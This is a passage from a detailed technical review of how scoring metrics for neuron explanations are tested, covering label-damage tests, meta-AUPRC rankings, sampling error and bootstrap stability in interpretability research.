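B is the set of images that activate the unit most, and p(t | B) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that concept t describes all of them. The second term is the probability that t describes the top images of an arbitrary unit in the layer. Subtracting it penalises concepts that would fit almost any unit, and λ controls how strongly.

WPMI still has a cutoff, because B contains only the top 28 images. The authors' preferred version, SoftWPMI, instead gives each image a probability of belonging to B, but it has a cutoff too. The probability falls only slightly, from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and then drops to zero. In a probe set of 50,000 images, SoftWPMI in effect uses only the top 0.2%. Within that group, it uses the order of the activations, not their values.

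The softening probably also helps by limiting how much a few odd images can hurt a good label. In WPMI, one top image that CLIP scores as a very poor match can ruin a label, since a probability of 1 in 100,000 contributes −11.5 to the sum of logarithms. In SoftWPMI, the same image contributes at worst about −6.2 if it ranks first and −3.5 if it ranks hundredth.

On the output units of a ResNet-50, SoftWPMI picked the right class for 77% of units on average over four probe sets, compared with 61% for WPMI and 10% for cosine. The authors chose WPMI's settings based on results on this network's outputs, so the figures for SoftWPMI and WPMI may be somewhat inflated. They say cosine did poorly because it gives too much weight to images that don't activate the unit highly.

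The constant-shift experiment suggests another explanation for SoftWPMI's advantage over cosine. CLIP's raw similarities tend to lie in a narrow band above zero, so every concept's list of values is nearly constant and cosine has trouble telling the concepts apart. Subtracting each list's mean would remove the constant part without discarding any images. The 2022 comparison didn't include Pearson correlation, which does this, so it can't show how much of SoftWPMI's advantage comes from concentrating on the top images.

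## Tests with missing and added labels

In the six-image example, "animal" scored as high as "pet" on precision, and "dog" and "cat" scored as high as "pet" on recall. Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests for these mistakes, which help rule out some of the many scores in use. They modelled the tests on earlier sanity checks for saliency maps (pictures that highlight the pixels behind a prediction). Each test takes a label that fits a unit, damages it at random and checks whether the score falls.

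### Two ways to damage a label

Let cᵢ be 1 if input i carries the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be the number of ones among n inputs. The missing-labels test removes about half of the ones:

c⁻ᵢ = cᵢ with probability 1/2, otherwise 0

The result imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test keeps every 1 and changes some of the zeros:

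c⁺ᵢ = 1 if cᵢ = 1; otherwise 1 with probability C/(n − C), and 0 if not

There are n − C zeros, so on average C of them change and the concept becomes twice as common. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

For a score s and a unit with activations a, the change is

Δs = s(a, damaged labels) − s(a, original labels).

Oikarinen and colleagues first rescale every score to run from 0 to 1. They then count the units for which the score falls by more than 0.001 (Δs < −0.001), regardless of how large the fall is. A score passes if more than 90% of units meet this threshold in both tests.

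The lamp unit from the earlier sections illustrates the expected test results. Accuracy here is the share of places where the unit's mask and the label agree.

| Score | Original labels | Half removed | Doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Recall | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IoU | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| Correlation (of the mask) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

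Adding lamp labels to random places raises precision slightly, because the unit is active at a few of those places. Removing labels leaves recall unchanged, because the unit covers the same share of the lamps that are still labeled. Removing half of the lamp labels improves accuracy. The unit missed most of the lamps, so removing a label usually turns a disagreement into an agreement. Accuracy improves in this way whenever recall is below 0.5.

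### The units and their labels

The tests need units with a correct label to damage. Oikarinen and colleagues used eight groups, six from vision and two from language.

| Units | Network | "Correct" concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 outputs, 400 of them for broader classes | ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | The class |
| 2,048 hidden units | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Highest IoU |
| 365 outputs | ResNet-18, trained on places | The class |
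| 512 hidden units | ResNet-18, trained on places | Highest IoU |
| 112 concept units | Concept bottleneck model for birds | The concept used in training |
| 112 linear probes | CLIP, on the same birds | The concept used in training |
| 500 outputs | GPT-2 small | The predicted word or word piece |
| 500 outputs | GPT-2 XL | The predicted word or word piece |

(A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity.)

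For outputs, concept units and probes, training determines what each unit should respond to. Nobody knows the right label for a hidden unit, so the researchers chose the class or broader class with the highest IoU when the top 0.5% of images counted as active, according to the appendix. This gives every hidden unit a "correct" concept, even if the unit matches nothing on the list well.

The choice of labels also gives IoU an advantage in the extra-labels test, because a high IoU is more likely to fall. IoU's near-perfect results on hidden units are therefore not independent evidence for it. Correlation's results are more convincing, because it was not used to choose those labels and still fell on every hidden unit in both tests.

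The researchers did not set the activation cutoff the same way for all eight groups. For hidden units, they kept the 0.5% cutoff for every score. For the other groups, they tuned the cutoff separately for each score on a random 5% of the units and ran the tests on the rest.

Alongside the real units, they simulated an ideal one that is 1 wherever the concept is present and 0 everywhere else. Only the concept frequency can affect its results. They tried 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with 1,000 runs of 500,000 inputs at each frequency. (The highest value is just under half because a concept on more than half of the inputs can't double.)

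### Which scores pass

The next table gives the percentage of cases in which each score fell by more than 0.001. As before, the score names treat the unit as the detector, so the paired names are the reverse of NeuronEval's. Figures for real units are averages over the eight groups, and those for the ideal unit over the five frequencies.

| Score | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal unit | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal unit |
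|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | | | | |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Cosine | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| AUPRC, activations split into high and low | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| **Unclear** | | | | |
| AUPRC, inputs ranked by activation | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 |
| **Fail with extra labels** | | | | |
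| Precision | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 |
| Inverse AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 |
| **Fail with missing labels** | | | | |
| Recall | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 |
| **Fail both** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
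| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 |
| **Computed on top-and-random samples** | | | | |
| Correlation | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 |
| Spearman correlation | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 |

Five of the 18 scores pass, including the version of AUPRC that splits a unit's activations into high and low. The version that ranks inputs by activation narrowly fails because of the ideal unit at a concept frequency of 49.9%. The chance level of AUPRC equals the concept frequency, so when doubling the labels puts them on nearly every input, almost any ranking scores close to 1.

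Randomly removing labels leaves recall unchanged on average, so it rises for some units and falls for others by chance. Recall's 45.7% therefore doesn't mean that it detects missing labels almost half of the time. Most of the results use one random draw per unit. When the researchers averaged 100 draws for the ViT outputs, recall fell on 39% of units instead of 47%, while the figure for correlation stayed above 99.9%.

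WPMI's result depends on λ, which sets how heavily the score penalises common concepts. If λ is too small, the score barely penalises added labels. In the extra-labels test, the WPMI score fell for all of the hidden units but for none of the GPT-2 outputs.

IoU and F1 vary more across groups than their averages suggest. On their project page, Oikarinen and colleagues say a metric passes if its score falls at least 90% of the time "in each setting". If that means each of the eight groups, only correlation and cosine pass. In the missing-labels test on the outputs of the places network, IoU and F1 fell for 56.8% of units, and AUPRC, which passes on average, fell for 84.4%.

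A very small active region would explain the low figure for IoU. With A active inputs, C labelled inputs and an overlap of x, removing half of the labels changes IoU from x/(A + C − x) to about x/(2A + C − x), which is always lower but only slightly lower if A is small. For example, if a unit is active on four images, all correctly labelled, from a class of 100, its IoU is 0.04. If three of the four keep their labels while the class shrinks to about half, IoU rises to nearly 0.06. If two keep them, IoU falls by about 0.0015, and small chance differences in how many other labels are removed decide whether the fall exceeds 0.001. IoU would then count as falling on only about half of such units. The tuned cutoff may have been this strict for the places outputs. If so, the result is a warning about tiny active regions more than about IoU.

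### Rare concepts

Most of the failures have the same cause. Oikarinen and colleagues derive how each score that compares two masks changes for the ideal unit. Here p is the concept frequency, which they write as γ.

| Score | Half of the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.5 | 0 |
| Recall | 0 | −0.5 |
| IoU | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| F1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Accuracy | −p/2 | −p |
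| Balanced accuracy | −p / (2(2 − p)) | −0.25 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | −0.25 | −p / (2(1 − p)) |

IoU falls by half in both tests, however rare the concept is. Accuracy falls only by the share of inputs whose labels changed. For a class that appears in one image in a thousand, removing half of the labels lowers accuracy by 0.0005, less than the 0.001 required to count as a fall. Doubling the labels lowers it by exactly 0.001, and 48.4% of the simulated runs count as a fall.

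AUC behaves like balanced accuracy here. When half of a rare concept's images lose their labels, they still rank at the top and now count against the unit, but they lower AUC only slightly because they are a tiny fraction of all the unlabelled images it averages over. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves a related result: correcting a mistake between two neighbours in the ranking improves AUC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but improves AUPRC more near the top. The AUPRC that ranks inputs by activation therefore drops by half for the ideal unit when half the labels are removed.

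The bird data show the same effect on real units. Every concept in that data appears in at least 5% of the images, and AUC fell for every unit in the missing-labels test. AUC fell for 21% of the ViT outputs, whose single classes each appear in 0.1% of the images.

Correlation doesn't have this problem, and its change is easy to calculate for any unit, ideal or not. Random damage weakens the link between labels and activations by a predictable amount. In a large probe set, the correlation r becomes about

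r × √((1 − p) / (2 − p)) when half of the labels disappear

r × √((1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))) when the labels double.

Neither square root can exceed 0.71, so a positive correlation falls by at least 29%. On the rescaled score, a correlation of 0.01 is enough for the average fall to exceed 0.001. This explains why correlation passes consistently, even on hidden units whose "correct" label is doubtful.

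The ideal unit's activations and labels are all zeros and ones, so Spearman correlation between them equals Pearson correlation if tied values share their average rank, as is standard. But in the simulation with a frequency of 1%, Spearman fell by 0.008 when labels were removed and Pearson fell by 0.147, so the code must have handled ties in another way. An arbitrary order among ties would make the ranks noisy. Oikarinen and colleagues instead attribute Spearman's failure to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor carry the concept.

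With average ranks, the maximum Spearman correlation for a 0.1% concept is 0.055. Removing half of the labels lowers the correlation of a unit at that maximum to 0.039. On the rescaled score, this is a fall of 0.008, eight times what the test requires. Spearman's very low maximum for rare concepts is still a disadvantage, but the tests are weak evidence against Spearman correlation as people normally compute it.

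### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes the tests when calculated on all inputs or on a uniform sample. It fails on a top-and-random sample, in which half of the inputs come from a unit's highest activations and half are random (in these tests, 25 from the top 0.2% and 25 random). Language-model researchers adopted this sampling method because labelling every input with a large model is expensive.

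The shortcut hides extra labels. Each random input has a chance p of gaining one, so the chance that at least one of the 25 does is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

This gives 93% for a concept frequency of 10%, 22% for 1% and 2.5% for 0.1%. In simulations, the correlation fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs. When no random input in the sample gains a label, the damaged labels are identical to the original ones, so the score can't change.

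Missing labels are much easier to detect because about half of the labelled inputs among the top 25 lose their labels. The sample therefore makes correlation behave like precision, which is calculated only from active inputs and does not fall when a label is too broad.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for units of the language model GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence. Oikarinen and colleagues think top-and-random sampling explains why such explanations could have high correlations but fairly low F1 scores.

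A sample can safely include extra high-activation inputs if the calculation gives them less weight. An input that was 100 times as likely to be sampled should count one hundredth as much. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, to estimate correlation from a limited number of human ratings.

### Changing the tests

Removing half the labels and requiring a fall of 0.001 are arbitrary choices. Oikarinen and colleagues varied both on the ViT outputs. In one version they kept 75% of the labels or increased their number by a third, and in another they kept 33% or tripled them. The same five scores passed both tests each time, though IoU came close to failing when 75% of the labels remained, where its score fell on 92.4% of units.

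Some individual results did change. Accuracy fell on 63% of units when the labels doubled and on 99.9% when they tripled, because under the formula, tripling the labels of a 0.1% concept lowers the ideal unit's accuracy by 0.002, while doubling them lowers it by 0.001. Precision detected missing labels on 96% of units in the standard test but on only 75% when three quarters of the labels remained.

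The minimum drop in score that counts as a detection matters more for some scores than the paper suggests. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the detection rate of inverse balanced accuracy in the extra-labels test from 23% to 99.8% of the ViT outputs. This score already detected missing labels on 97%, so it would pass both tests on this layer. The detection rate of AUC in the missing-labels test rose from 21% to 78%, which is still a failure. The five scores that passed at 0.001 also passed at 0.0001 and 0.01.

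Oikarinen and colleagues also propose a definition with no fixed tolerance, under which a score passes if its fall for the ideal unit stays above some positive amount however rare the concept becomes. IoU passes because its fall is always 0.5, while inverse balanced accuracy fails because its fall, p / (2(1 − p)), shrinks towards zero as p does. This definition better captures what the tests measure, since changing a fixed tolerance only changes how rare a concept must be before a failing score's fall drops below it. The paper gives the formulas needed to check the definition only for scores that compare masks, but the square-root formulas above show that correlation also passes.

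Another objection is that real label errors aren't random. The other images covered by "dog" look much more like a beagle than random photographs do, and they are more likely to activate a beagle unit. To check whether this matters, the researchers replaced the random changes with related classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They gave each of the 1,000 single-class ViT outputs the smallest broader class that contained its own. For the 400 outputs for broader classes, they used the largest subclass.

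| Score | Missing: random | Missing: WordNet | Extra: random | Extra: WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 51.6% | 54.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Inverse AUC | 99.2% | 97.1% | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Accuracy | 44.7% | 31.3% | 46.1% | 71.4% |

The paper calls the results essentially identical. That is fair for passing and failing, since no score crosses 90% in either direction, but not for the scores themselves, one of which changes from 0% to 64.5%. The size of the WordNet classes probably explains this change. Random doubling adds labels to 0.1% of the images, which lowers inverse balanced accuracy by about 0.0005. A broader class that covers ten ImageNet classes adds labels to 0.9% of the images, which lowers it by about 0.0045 if the added images don't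 activate the unit.

The WordNet check also used only output units, which are trained to distinguish a beagle from other dogs. A hidden unit may respond to several breeds, so a broader label might be correct for it. No one has tested whether the scores handle related classes equally well in hidden layers.

### When random labels raise IoU

IoU falls on average whenever labels disappear, but extra labels can raise it. Suppose every unlabelled input gains a label with probability q. The overlap grows by q times the number of active, unlabelled inputs, and the union grows by q times the number of inactive, unlabelled ones. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it if the added amounts form a larger fraction than the original, so IoU rises when

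(active and unlabelled) / (inactive and unlabelled) > IoU.

At Network Dissection's cutoff, this can't happen to a unit that counts as a detector. At most 0.5% of places are active, and the concept must cover less than half of all places for doubling to be possible, so at least 49.5% are inactive and unlabelled. The left side is then at most about 0.01, well below the acceptance threshold of 0.04.

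With a loose cutoff, the pass is no longer guaranteed. Take 1,000,000 places of which 20% are active, 5% carry the label and 1.5% do both:

| | Original labels | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Active places | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Labelled places | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Overlap | 15,000 | 24,737 |
| Union | 235,000 | 275,263 |
| IoU | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| Correlation (of the mask) | 0.057 | 0.039 |

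The original label is a weak but real match, with 1.5 times the overlap expected by chance. Adding the label to another 50,000 random places raises its IoU by 41%. This happens because the chance level discussed earlier rises with the size of the concept when the active region is large. Correlation subtracts the overlap expected by chance, so it correctly falls.

The experiments were unlikely to reveal this because the 0.5% cutoff applied to all the hidden units, and the other groups had labels that fitted them by design. The problem is more relevant to studies that score a unit's lower activations, where the active region can be very large. Researchers running such studies can check the inequality from the counts used to compute the IoU, or also report correlation.

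Cosine similarity has a similar weakness, because doubling the labels raises the cosine of a nearly constant unit from about √p to √(2p). Cosine passed because the units in the experiments were mostly close to zero when their concept was absent. On their conference poster, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU, but not cosine.

### What passing and failing mean

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary for a reliable score but not sufficient. An intentionally bad score shows why they can't be sufficient. Let

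s = 1 − |A − C| / (A + C),

which compares only the sizes of the active region and the concept. For the ideal unit it starts at 1 and falls by 1/3 in both tests at every frequency, just like F1. Yet it would also give a perfect score to a lamp label on a unit that responds only to beaches, provided that beaches and lamps were equally common.

The bad score passes because the tests only shrink or enlarge a correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real errors are of this kind, with labels that are too narrow or too broad. For example, the label "cat" is too narrow for a unit that responds to cats and cars. The label "lamp" for a unit that responds to bedside tables fits this pattern less well, because it includes lamps elsewhere and leaves out bedside tables without lamps. A score could pass both tests and still handle that mistake badly.

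Failing a test is more informative than passing one, but a score that fails can still be useful for a particular job. Precision shows what is usually present when a unit is active. Recall doesn't change when labels are missing at random, which is an advantage if the labels are known to be incomplete. The evidence supports only the conclusion that none of these scores should be used alone to choose between a broad label and a narrow one.

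A score that fails one test can be improved by combining it with a score that fails the other. F1, for example, is the harmonic mean of precision, which fails the test with added labels, and recall, which fails the test with missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the harmonic mean on other pairs. Balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy each fail one test, but their harmonic mean passed both for the ideal unit, the ViT outputs and the hidden units of ResNet-50.

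Other pairs were less reliable. Recall combined with inverse balanced accuracy passed for the ideal unit but detected missing labels on only 64% of the hidden ResNet-50 units. Precision combined with inverse AUC still failed the extra-labels test, as expected, since both scores have the same weakness.

Scores that pass these tests can also require more data to estimate accurately. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives limits on the estimation error. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the limit for accuracy is 0.014. For IoU, it is about 0.14 if only 100 inputs are active or labelled, because the other inputs don't enter the formula. For AUC, it is also about 0.14 when the concept appears in 1% of inputs, and it grows as the concept becomes rarer.

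In the same paper's simulations, accuracy settled fastest even for a concept with a frequency of 0.1%. The few inputs that contain the concept hardly affect accuracy, which makes it stable but also makes it fail the tests. For a rare concept, IoU does respond to bad labels, but a researcher who switches to it from accuracy may need many more images before small differences between labels' scores are meaningful.

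## Tests on units whose concept is known

Oikarinen and colleagues test whether the correct label gets the best score among a thousand real labels, many of them closely related. They use units whose training determines their concept, such as an ImageNet classifier's output for "beagle". Damaging a correct label doesn't test this, because it shows only whether the score responds to the damage.

### Ranking pairs of units and labels

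The researchers take a group of units and a list of labels and score every possible pair. They put the pairs from all the units into one ranking and calculate the area under its precision-recall curve, which they call meta-AUPRC. The formula is the one for AUPRC, with pairs in place of images. At each correct pair, take the share of pairs ranked that high or higher that are correct, then average these shares. Here are invented scores for two output units and three labels:

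| | "Beagle" | "Dog" | "Bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle unit | 0.9 (correct) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bus unit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 (correct) |

The first and third pairs in the ranking are correct, and the second is wrong. The share of pairs that are correct so far is 1/1 at the first pair and 2/3 at the third, so meta-AUPRC, the average of the two, is 0.83. A metric that ranks every correct pair first gets 1, and guessing gets about one divided by the number of labels.

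Each unit's best label is right in this example, but Meta-AUPRC is below 1 because the beagle unit's score for "dog" is higher than the bus unit's score for "bus". Metrics therefore do better on this test if their scores are comparable between units. This matters when labels are accepted by a threshold, since any threshold that accepts "bus" for the bus unit would also accept "dog" for the beagle unit. It matters less when choosing the best label for a single unit.

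### Average results

The paper reports eight settings in the caption of its results table but lists ten in the appendix, and the detailed results match the published averages only if all ten are counted. Four of the ten use the outputs of the same ViT-B/16 classifier, so the ten settings are not independent trials. Oikarinen and colleagues say on their project page that the test covers more than a million pairs.

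| Score | Average meta-AUPRC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.6 |
| Cosine | 0.867 | 2.3 |
| AUPRC, activations split into high and low | 0.841 | 3.9 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | 6.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.809 | 7.1 |
| Recall | 0.804 | 7.9 |
| WPMI | 0.800 | 7.3 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 7.3 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.765 | 11.0 |
| AUC | 0.757 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy | 0.721 | 10.8 |
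| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 8.8 |
| AUPRC, inputs ranked by activation | 0.690 | 9.3 |
| Precision | 0.672 | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.661 | 10.7 |
| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 0.342 | 15.4 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 16.2 |

The five scores that passed the missing-labels and extra-labels tests also rank highest here. Correlation is in the top three in every setting. Below the top three, the averages are close together and less informative, because several scores do very well in some settings and very badly in others.

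### Where the order changes

The next table shows four of the ten settings, all of which use labels from the dataset. The second setting adds 400 broader classes, such as groups of related animals, as both labels and units.

| Score | ImageNet classes | With broader classes | Bird-concept units | GPT-2 small outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Cosine | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.991 |
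| AUPRC, activations split | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.671 | 0.988 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.639 | 0.957 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.966 |
| AUC | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.896 | 0.728 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.776 | 0.901 |
| AUPRC, inputs ranked by activation | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.931 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.396 | 0.975 |

Precision falls from 0.999 to 0.083 when the list includes broader classes. As with "animal" in the six-image example, a label that is too broad can score as high as the right one. When the list has only single classes, no broader label is available, so precision looks nearly perfect. Precision also beats IoU on GPT-2's outputs, where the labels are single tokens and none of them includes another. The known-concept test can therefore reveal a score's bias only if the list includes the labels that the bias favors.

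Recall has the opposite bias, toward labels that are too narrow, but falls only to 0.859. The mix of units probably raises its score, because 1,000 of the 1,400 units stand for single classes, and choosing too narrow a label is mainly a risk for the other 400.

The version of AUPRC that ranks inputs by activation does surprisingly badly with broader classes. On the same ViT outputs, its score fell for more than 99% of units when the researchers replaced a class with its smallest broader class, so the right label usually scores higher than that alternative. But the right label could still score lower than a much broader label, such as "animal", or than a wrong label on another unit, and meta-AUPRC counts both cases.

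On the bird-concept units, AUC scores 0.896 and correlation scores 0.888, a gap that could easily be due to chance with about 107 test units. The difference between AUC's good result here and its poor one on GPT-2 is more important. AUC works poorly for rare concepts, and most tokens are much rarer than the bird concepts.

IoU reaches only 0.639 on the bird units, far below correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that no single cutoff works well for all units, and the ceiling on IoU helps explain why. If one bird concept covers 5% of images and another covers 40%, a cutoff of 10% limits a perfect unit's IoU to 0.50 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A wrong label for one unit can then easily score higher than the right label for another. ImageNet's single classes all have the same frequency, so one cutoff suits them, and IoU is nearly perfect. GPT-2's tokens also vary in frequency,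 but this doesn't cause the same trouble because only one token can come next, so wrong labels overlap little with the active positions.

Three settings used SigLIP's estimates as concept labels instead of the dataset's labels. The AUPRC that splits activations scored highest in all three, 0.01 to 0.05 above correlation. It is better suited to graded estimates than to yes-or-no labels, and it depends only on the order of SigLIP's probabilities, not their scale.

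On the ImageNet classes, Spearman scored 0.002, while AUC scored 0.942. With equally common concepts and no tied activations, the two should rank the pairs identically, so the gap is further evidence that the code handled tied labels in an unusual way. But Spearman also scored only 0.021 with SigLIP's estimates for these classes, which should have few ties. That low score seems to reflect a real weakness of the metric, since most of the ranking then depends on tiny differences between images that don't show the concept.

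Some combined scores also do well. With broader classes and true labels, the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC reached 0.898, better than IoU but worse than correlation. Combining precision with AUC gave 0.889 with true labels but 0.008 with SigLIP's estimates, so a combination that works with one source of labels can fail with another.

### Cutoffs tuned on other units

As in the tests with damaged labels, the researchers tuned the activation cutoff for each score on a random 5% of the units. They kept the cutoff with the highest meta-AUPRC and reported results on the other 95%. Using separate units keeps the tuning from inflating a score's results. The paper doesn't report the chosen cutoffs.

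Five per cent of the bird units is only five or six units, so chance could have affected their cutoffs. A poor choice of cutoff may explain part of IoU's low result on the bird units.

The tuning also makes masks look better than they would in ordinary use. The test tunes IoU's cutoff for each group of units, but someone studying hidden units has no correct labels to tune on. Reusing a cutoff from output units is risky because the best value depends on how often the concept appears. An ImageNet class covers 0.1% of images and a bird concept at least 5%, so a cutoff that suits one could be fifty times too strict or too loose for the other. Correlation avoids the problem of choosing a cutoff, which is a stronger argument for it than its lead of 0.06 over IoU.

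### Output units and hidden units

Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these results, because output units may differ systematically from hidden ones. A hidden unit may respond to both snow and dogs, or to something no label describes, and in those cases there is no single correct concept to test against.

The activations of output units also differ in form from those of hidden units. The researchers used outputs after the softmax or sigmoid function, so they are probabilities. A good classifier gives most images a probability near 0 or 1, much like a yes-or-no label, which suits correlation and cosine. Hidden units often have many moderate activations and a few very large ones, and the large ones can dominate a correlation.

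A unit's "known" concept is the one it was trained to detect, and the unit may not detect it accurately. The linear probes for bird concepts reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the concept bottleneck model, and the best meta-AUPRC on the probes was only 0.468. Low values like this may be due more to the units than to the scoring metrics. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the labels for the probes came from the dataset or from SigLIP.

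### Sampling error

A score can also choose the wrong label because the probe set is small. The limits on estimation error already quoted from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the same three researchers, all come from one formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on a random probe set is at most

r = √(log(2/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of inputs that effectively count towards the score. For accuracy, m is the size of the probe set. For precision it is the number of active inputs, for recall the number of labelled ones, and for IoU the number that are either. For AUC, m is np(1 − p), where n is the number of inputs and p the concept frequency.

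If a researcher tries many labels, the limit has to hold for all of them at once, so δ is divided by the number of labels. Suppose the probe set has 50,000 images, the unit is active on 250, the concept appears in 50, and 40 images are both. With 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Score | Inputs that count | Limit for one label | Limit across 1,000 similar labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
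| IoU | 260 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
| Precision | 250 | 0.086 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| AUC | about 50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The chosen label's true score can be lower than the best label's by up to twice the limit in the last column. For AUC, this gap can reach about 0.65, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. A tighter activation cutoff raises the limit for precision, because precision is then computed from fewer inputs. Loosening the cutoff from 0.5% to 2% would halve that limit.

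In simulations with a concept on 0.1% of inputs, AUC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. The paper suggests that switching to another score can help when AUC has this problem. But the comparison uses absolute errors, and the scores differed greatly in size. The simulated unit was active on 5% of inputs, so its true recall was 0.90 and its true IoU only 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error would be about 0.095 for recall and 0.006 for IoU, or about a tenth of the true recall and a third of the true IoU. An error matters when it is large compared with the differences in score between labels, so even a small absolute error can matter.

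AUC also did much better on real output units. For the outputs of a ResNet-50 and the classes they predict, its error fell well below that of the other scores as the number of images grew. According to the paper, this is because these units separate their classes especially well. An AUC near 1 has little room to vary, which the general formula doesn't account for.

### How often the best label changes

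*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the bootstrap to measure how much a unit's label depends on the particular images in the probe set. It draws a new probe set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and labels the unit again. After 100 rounds, the share of rounds in which each label is chosen shows how stable the choice is.

| Network | Method | How often the top label won | Labels needed to cover 90% of rounds |
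|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |

Even on ResNet-50, Network Dissection gives a unit its most frequent label in only about four rounds out of five. The paper suggests that the method is more stable than CLIP-Dissect there because it uses the location of each concept. Using location can't be enough to make a method stable, since Network Dissection is far less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues found few ConvNeXt units with an IoU above the 0.04 threshold, and if many labels have similarly low IoUs, small changes in the images will change which label scores highest.

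The comparison doesn't show whether IoU itself gives stable labels, because the two methods differ in more than their scoring metrics. Running the bootstrap with IoU and correlation on the same units and labels would be more informative. It would also take little extra computation, since the networks only need to process the images once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 bootstrap rounds added about 30% to the running time.

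A label can be stable across bootstrap rounds and still be wrong. With cosine similarity, a unit with a high average activation would get a very common concept as its label in nearly every round. The bootstrap also reuses the same images, so if every photograph of a lamp in the probe set includes a bedside table, resampling cannot distinguish the two concepts.

The paper also builds a set of labels that should contain the best one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes that the best label's true score is higher than every other label's by some margin. For IoU with 1,000 labels, the formula above requires about 2,100 active or labelled inputs to find the best label with 95% confidence if the margin is 0.1, and about 212,000 if it is 0.01. The proof also assumes that the 100 rounds are independent samples from the full population of images, but they all come from one probe set.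 If that set is unrepresentative, the rounds can all produce the same wrong label, so the true probability is probably lower than the guaranteed one.

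## Scores when labels come from raters or generated images

Broden and ImageNet have labels for a fixed list of concepts. Many newer methods instead describe units in free text, such as "vibrant green elements in nature". No dataset marks which images fit that description. To score it, a researcher has to get labels from people or another model, or generate images that match it. Each source provides labels for different images, which limits the scores a researcher can compute.

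| Source of labels | Images with labels | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who see a unit's top images | Those that activate the unit most | Precision |
| Raters who see a sample of the probe set | The sample | Any, with sampling and rater error |
| A model that matches images with text | All | Any, with the model's errors |
| A model that generates images from text | The generated images only | Recall, AUC, mean activation difference |

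### Raters who see only the top images

Raters who look at a unit's top images can judge what fraction of them show the concept, which is precision. They never see images where the concept is present but the unit is inactive, so their answers can't be used to estimate recall. A broader label can't lower precision, so raters should accept "animal" for a dog unit at least as readily as "dog".

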